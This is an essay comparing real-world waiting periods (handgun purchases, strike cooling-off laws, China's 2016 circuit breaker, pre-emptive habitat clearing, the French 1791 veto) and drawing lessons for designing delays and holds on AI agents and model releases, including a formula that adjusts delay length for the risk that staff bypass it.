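The best-known evidence that a compulsory wait prevents harm concerns American handguns. Some states make buyers wait several days between starting a purchase and collecting the gun. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths*, used every change in these state laws since 1970 to estimate that a wait reduced gun homicides by about 17 per cent. *Achieving health equity in US suicides* cites an estimate of 7 to 11 per cent fewer gun suicides, or 22 to 35 fewer a year in the average state.

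A state that chooses to introduce a wait may be changing in other ways too, so the researchers also looked at the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a temporary wait on some states from 1994. Gun homicides again fell by 17 per cent and gun suicides by about 6 per cent, according to *Waiting periods reduce deaths from guns, study suggests* (2017). This is stronger evidence, because those states hadn't chosen the wait. But the Act also introduced background checks in many of them, so the wait was not the only change. Luca (2020), in *The Case for Handgun Waiting Period Legislation*, told Vermont's legislators that introducing waits in every state that still lacked them would prevent about 900 gun homicides and 950 gun suicides a year.

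Other studies cast doubt on the homicide result. Research led by Griffin Edwards in The Economic Journal found that delays prevented suicides but not homicides, according to UAB's *Study shows that gun purchase delays can reduce suicide rates*. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimated the effects of six kinds of gun law from the fifth year after they began. For waiting periods, it found 1 per cent fewer gun homicides, with a plausible range from 13 per cent fewer to 14 per cent more, which excludes the 17 per cent fall. It also found 2 per cent fewer gun suicides, with a range from 9 per cent fewer to 6 per cent more. Most of this research is consistent with a modest effect on suicide, but the effect on homicide could easily be zero.

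Longer waits don't seem to work better. State waiting periods run from 3 to 14 days, and *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* reports that waits of 2 to 7 days reduced deaths most. This makes sense if the purpose is to outlast an impulse.

A waiting period for handguns can save a suicidal buyer because the crisis often passes before he can collect the gun. But an engineer who has argued for months that an agent is unsafe won't change her mind during a two-day wait unless she learns something new, and she may use the time to copy files for a journalist. The handgun evidence therefore applies best to sudden decisions, such as an angry clerk's plan to delete all the agent's supplier records. A company can often distinguish sudden decisions from settled ones by asking how long the person has held the view.

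A waiting period for buying a gun has no effect on someone who already owns one. Similarly, a two-day wait to obtain an administrator's password doesn't delay an engineer who already has it. If the company wants the wait to apply to her, the software has to delay the action itself.

### Cooling off before a strike

Strikes are closer to considered disagreement, since both sides have usually argued for months. Many Canadian provinces required a cooling-off period of 2 to 21 days before workers could strike. Cramton, Gunderson and Tracy (1999), in *The Effect of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Strikes and Wages*, studied 4,340 private-sector negotiations between 1967 and 1993, each covering at least 500 workers. The provinces had different rules and changed them at different times, so the researchers could estimate each rule's effect.

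About 16 per cent of large private-sector negotiations in Canada led to a strike. Each ten days of cooling off lowered the chance of a strike by only about 1 percentage point, which could easily be luck. The plausible range runs from a decrease of about 9 points to an increase of 8, so a useful effect and a harmful one are both still possible. The result for the length of strikes is firmer because it draws on almost 13,000 strikes of all sizes. The average effect on length was zero, and a change of more than about 17 per cent in either direction is unlikely.

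Dachis, Campolieti and Hebdon, in *The Impact of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Strike Activity and Wage Settlements*, used Canadian data from 1978 to 2008 and found that bargaining laws had no significant effect on how often workers went on strike. Cramton and colleagues suggest that unions and employers already use whatever methods of settling disputes work for them, so requiring a particular method by law adds little. They also cite the complaint that compulsory conciliation, in which an official tries to help the two sides agree, causes delays that intensify the dispute and let each side prepare for a strike.

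The cooling-off periods did seem to favour employers. Wages settled about 4 per cent lower for each ten days of waiting, although legislators had meant the rule to be neutral. A likely reason is that waiting weakens the threat to strike, for instance by giving the employer time to build up stock. Similarly, if a company made staff wait two weeks before refusing to work with an AI agent, the rule could shift power to managers even if the number of refusals stayed the same. Staff who noticed this would have good reason to distrust the rule.

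Compulsory votes were more effective. Strikes were about 7 percentage points less common where the law required a majority of union members to approve them. This is surprising because many unions required a vote anyway, but it fits the idea that a vote prevents the keenest members from acting for everyone. A company worried about people acting alone might therefore benefit more from requiring several people to agree than from imposing a delay.

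### The rush before a halt

Stock exchanges use waits to stop panic selling. A circuit breaker halts all trading when a market index moves by a set percentage. China introduced one on 4 January 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the index of 300 leading shares moved 5 per cent from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 per cent.

The index fell 5 per cent on the first day, which triggered a 15-minute halt. Seven minutes after trading resumed, the fall reached 7 per cent. On 7 January, the index hit both limits again, and the whole session lasted half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days. According to BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), the regulator said the circuit breaker had amplified the market's swings.

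*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) presents a mathematical model of how the prospect of a trading halt could make investors sell sooner. An investor who holds $200 of shares, half of them bought with borrowed money, can normally sell as the price falls, before she owes more than she owns. During a halt she can't, and if the shares have lost half their value by the time trading resumes, she has nothing left. She therefore sells before the halt, as do other investors who have borrowed, and their sales push the price towards the limit that triggers it. Once the market closes, nobody can safely hold shares with borrowed money, so the price has to fall until the more pessimistic investors will hold them.

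Economists call this the magnet effect. Because of it, a regulator who sets the limit using prices from before the rule existed will underestimate how often the rule will halt trading.

The model leaves out the problems that halts are meant to solve, such as missing information, so it can show the harms of a halt much better than the benefits. Its predictions do have some support in market data. The final version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares them with trades in US share-index futures from 2013 to 2020 (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). As the market fell towards the 7 per cent limit, trading increased and prices swung more sharply, and the swings grew faster near the limit. But prices tend to swing more in any falling market, so some of this would probably have happened without a circuit breaker.

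The outcome of China's trial has other explanations. BOFIT notes that a six-month ban on sales by major shareholders was about to expire, which gave others a reason to sell first. The 5 per cent limit was also very tight for such a volatile market, and would have halted trading 20 times the previous summer. The first halt in the United States, in October 1997, also followed a fairly small fall, about 4.5 per cent. Prices fell rapidly after trading resumed, and the market closed early but steadied the next day. Regulators then set much wider limits.

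An automatic pause on an AI agent could set off a similar rush. Suppose the payments company's software pauses all payments if more than ten in five minutes go to newly opened accounts, and a counter on the screen has reached eight. A clerk with an urgent payment to a new account has a reason to send it immediately, and so has her colleague. Their two payments bring the count to ten, so one more will pause everyone's payments. The company could avoid this by hiding the counter, or by telling staff that urgent payments can still go through during a pause once a second person has checked them, which gives them less reason to hurry.

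### Clearing land before protection applies

People can also act before a restriction applies to them. The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids landowners to damage the habitat of a protected species living on their land. It doesn't restrict owners of land where the species could live but doesn't yet, so they can legally avoid the rule by making the land unsuitable first.

*Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) tests for this behaviour in North Carolina, where the red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pine trees. Under federal guidelines from 1985, a colony could cost a landowner between $30,000 and $200,000 in timber they were no longer allowed to cut. Lueck and Michael followed 1,199 forest plots from 1984 to 1990 and counted the woodpecker colonies near each one. The birds were more likely to move into plots with more colonies nearby.

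Owners with many woodpeckers nearby were more likely to cut their trees. For a stand of 50-year-old trees, the estimated chance of felling was 44.1 per cent with no colonies within 15 miles and 50.9 per cent with 171 colonies. Owners with many woodpeckers nearby also felled their trees about three years younger on average. Lueck and Michael think it more plausible that a few owners cut decades early than that everyone cut slightly early. The link was not statistically significant for colonies within five miles, perhaps because the rules already prevented some of those owners from felling anything. By their rough estimate, the early felling destroyed enough forest to support 25 to 76 colonies.

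The effect is modest, and something else about areas with many woodpeckers could explain part of it. It also arose under strict rules that offered owners no compensation. From 1995, officials promised no further restrictions to landowners who protected an agreed number of birds, which removed much of the reason to cut trees early.

In 1999, regulators in the same state proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, which took effect a few months later. During that delay, landowners developed 15 to 20 times as much wetland as they usually did in a year, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite.

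AI companies could respond to a new rule in the same way. If a legislature announces in June that, from January, every new model must wait 60 days before release, developers have six months to release whatever they have, tested or not. Similarly, if the wholesaler announced on Wednesday that changes to the payment limit would need a two-day wait from Monday, the treasurer would raise the limit on Thursday. The simplest remedy is to apply the wait as soon as it is announced, including to requests already made.

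### The French king's veto

Opponents of delay can cite a suspensive veto that preceded a revolution. The French constitution of 1791 let Louis XVI block laws temporarily. He had two months to decide whether to refuse a law, and he could not refuse taxes. A law he refused took effect without his consent if the next two legislatures passed it in the same terms. Each legislature sat for two years, so a law he refused in 1792 could not take effect before 1795.

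Within weeks, in late 1791, the king vetoed measures against nobles who had fled abroad and priests who refused an oath to the constitution. France went to war with Austria in April 1792 and was soon losing. In June, he vetoed two more laws, one to deport priests who had not taken the oath and the other to bring 20,000 provincial National Guards to a camp near Paris. On 20 June, a crowd broke into the Tuileries palace and demanded that he withdraw his vetoes. He put on a red cap, the symbol of the revolution, but did not give way.

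The legislature then got round one of the vetoes by inviting guardsmen to Paris for the festival of 14 July. Some stayed, and men from Marseille and Brest joined the attack on the palace on 10 August. The legislature suspended the king that day and brought the blocked laws into force. A new assembly abolished the monarchy in September.

The vetoes plainly angered people, as the crowd in June said, but they were far from the only grievance. The king had tried to flee the country a year earlier, many people suspected him of helping the enemy, and in July the commander of the invading army threatened to destroy Paris if anyone harmed the royal family. We can't know what would have happened in the summer of 1792 with a shorter veto or none. An absolute veto might have made the uprising happen sooner, and a king with no veto might still have fallen once the war went badly. By contrast, delays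 by the House of Lords have not provoked an attack on Parliament in more than a century.

Still, the French veto is a good example of terms to avoid. It could last for years, required no reasons, and blocked measures that their supporters considered urgent for the country's defence. Many of those supporters also saw the veto's holder as the danger. If the purchasing manager is suspected of favouring one supplier, even a short hold she places on a rival's payment will look like part of the offence.

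### Rivals who do not wait

A company that delays its own release can't make its competitors do the same. If the earlier group of ten were AI companies, each with a 5 per cent chance of releasing a system that harms everyone, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them did so. A wait that halves a company's own chance would lower this to only 39 per cent if one company adopted it, 32 per cent if five did, and 22 per cent if all ten did.

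A company can greatly reduce some harms by waiting alone. If the developer of the invoice agent spends nine days testing a new version, its own customers avoid the faults it finds, whatever other developers do. Waiting alone is much less effective against a harm that any one company can inflict on everybody. It may even increase the risk if customers leave for a rival that tests less. Suppose a wait halves the risk of a company's product, but a fifth of its customers move to a rival whose product is four times as risky as the company's was before the wait. The average risk to the original customers is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.2 times what it was.

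A reluctant person can also be persuaded to act by the belief that others will go ahead. In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might make an enormous bomb possible. Bostrom and colleagues recount that he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he judged that Germany was probably working on such a bomb and told his colleagues, which set off Britain's own project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. An AI company that hears rumours of a rival's progress could make the same mistake and end its wait early.

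Rivals sometimes wait together. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. It lasted well under a year, everyone knew what would end it, and the researchers were not selling competing products. AI companies have much more to lose by waiting. Anthropic chose a 14-day wait for itself, while its chief executive wants 60 to 90 days for everyone, which suggests that a voluntary wait is likely to be much shorter than one that binds competitors.

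One possible answer is for a company to promise to wait 60 days if its three largest rivals do the same, and 14 days if they don't. Someone outside the companies would have to check that they kept their promises, because a company that secretly broke the agreement would gain the most from it.

### Comparing the cases

The cases differ in whether the wait interrupts an impulse, whether people can tell when it will start or end, whether anyone uses the time to review the decision, and how much people lose by waiting.

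| Case | Impulse | Visible deadline | Credible review | Cost of waiting | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handgun purchase | Often, in suicides | Yes, a few days | A background check in some states | Low for most buyers | Probably fewer gun suicides |
| Canadian strikes | Rarely | Yes, 2 to 21 days | Usually before the wait, not during it | Lower wages | No clear change |
| Chinese trading halt | Partly, through panic | Yes, a known price limit | None | Being unable to sell | Sold before the halt |
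| Woodpecker habitat | No | No, it depended on the birds | None before the rules applied | Up to $200,000 | Felled trees early |
| French royal veto | No | Yes, but years away | None that opponents trusted | High in wartime | Found a way round it, then rebelled |

The wait for gun buyers, which most plausibly prevented harm, was short, imposed little burden and targeted impulsive acts. Buyers also couldn't avoid it by acting earlier, because it began only after they asked for the gun. Landowners and investors could act before the restriction applied, and many did. The table has only five rows, and the cases differ in many other ways, so it can suggest which features matter but not how much each one does.

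None of these people was waiting to act on an AI system's output or to switch one off. Some behaviour around AI is similar. Many users of AI agents click "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and staff often use personal AI accounts at work without permission. But neither finding comes from comparing people who faced a wait with people who didn't.

The developer of the invoice agent could make that comparison in its randomised trial of a one-hour hold on unusual payments. It would count how many users in each group split payments, paid directly through the bank, or used a colleague's login. If 2 per cent of users do any of these without a hold, the trial would need about 1,140 users in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 4 per cent. The developer should also record how many of the payments that users cancelled during the hold were wrong, because a hold that prevents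 some mistakes may be worth keeping even if it leads to a little evasion.

### Adding bypass to the length of a delay

The risk of bypass changes how long a delay should last. The basic formula balances the chance of finding a flaw against the cost of each day of delay. If the expected loss (pL) is $500,000, reviewers take an average of 10 days (s) to find a flaw, and delay costs $20,000 a day (c), the best wait is about 9.2 days.

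Now suppose that on each day of the delay there is a 1 per cent chance that someone at a customer's company installs the new version without permission, and that this would cost $2 million on average. The expected bypass cost, b, is 1 per cent of $2 million, or $20,000 a day. It adds to the cost of waiting, so the formula becomes

T = s × ln(pL/((c + b)s)) = 10 × ln(500,000 ÷ 400,000) ≈ 2.2 days.

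Accounting for bypass reduces the best wait from about nine days to about two. A developer that ignored bypass and waited 9.2 days would prevent $300,000 of expected losses at a cost of about $367,000, leaving it $67,000 worse off than if it hadn't waited. If b rose above $30,000 a day, the best wait would be zero.

Making the delay harder or less tempting to bypass can often serve the developer better than shortening it. If the developer gives customers with urgent problems a safe temporary fix, and this halves b to $10,000, the best wait rises to 5.1 days. If the wait calms people and saves $5,000 a day by preventing rash decisions, b is negative and the best wait is about 12 days.

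The formula assumes that the risk of bypass is the same every day, which fits people who gradually run out of patience. The landowners' rush to drain wetlands was different because the announcement itself caused the damage. Suppose announcing the delay costs the developer $100,000 in rushed installations, however long the delay lasts. Shortening the wait would not reduce that cost, so 9.2 days is still the best length. The net gain falls from about $117,000 to $17,000, and if the rush cost more than $117,000, the developer would do better not to announce a delay.

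The number of customers who bypass the wait may also jump on a particular day. If the developer promises the new version by the 14th and then postpones it, customers who planned around that date may install it themselves on the 15th. The developer should promise a date it can keep, and tell customers before that date if the release will be late.

A company can estimate b from its own records. If 50 delays of four days each led to two bypasses, b is two in 200 days, or 1 per cent a day. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 3.6 per cent a day. The records will also miss bypasses that left no trace, so the company should treat the count as a minimum and survey staff anonymously about how often they bypass delays.
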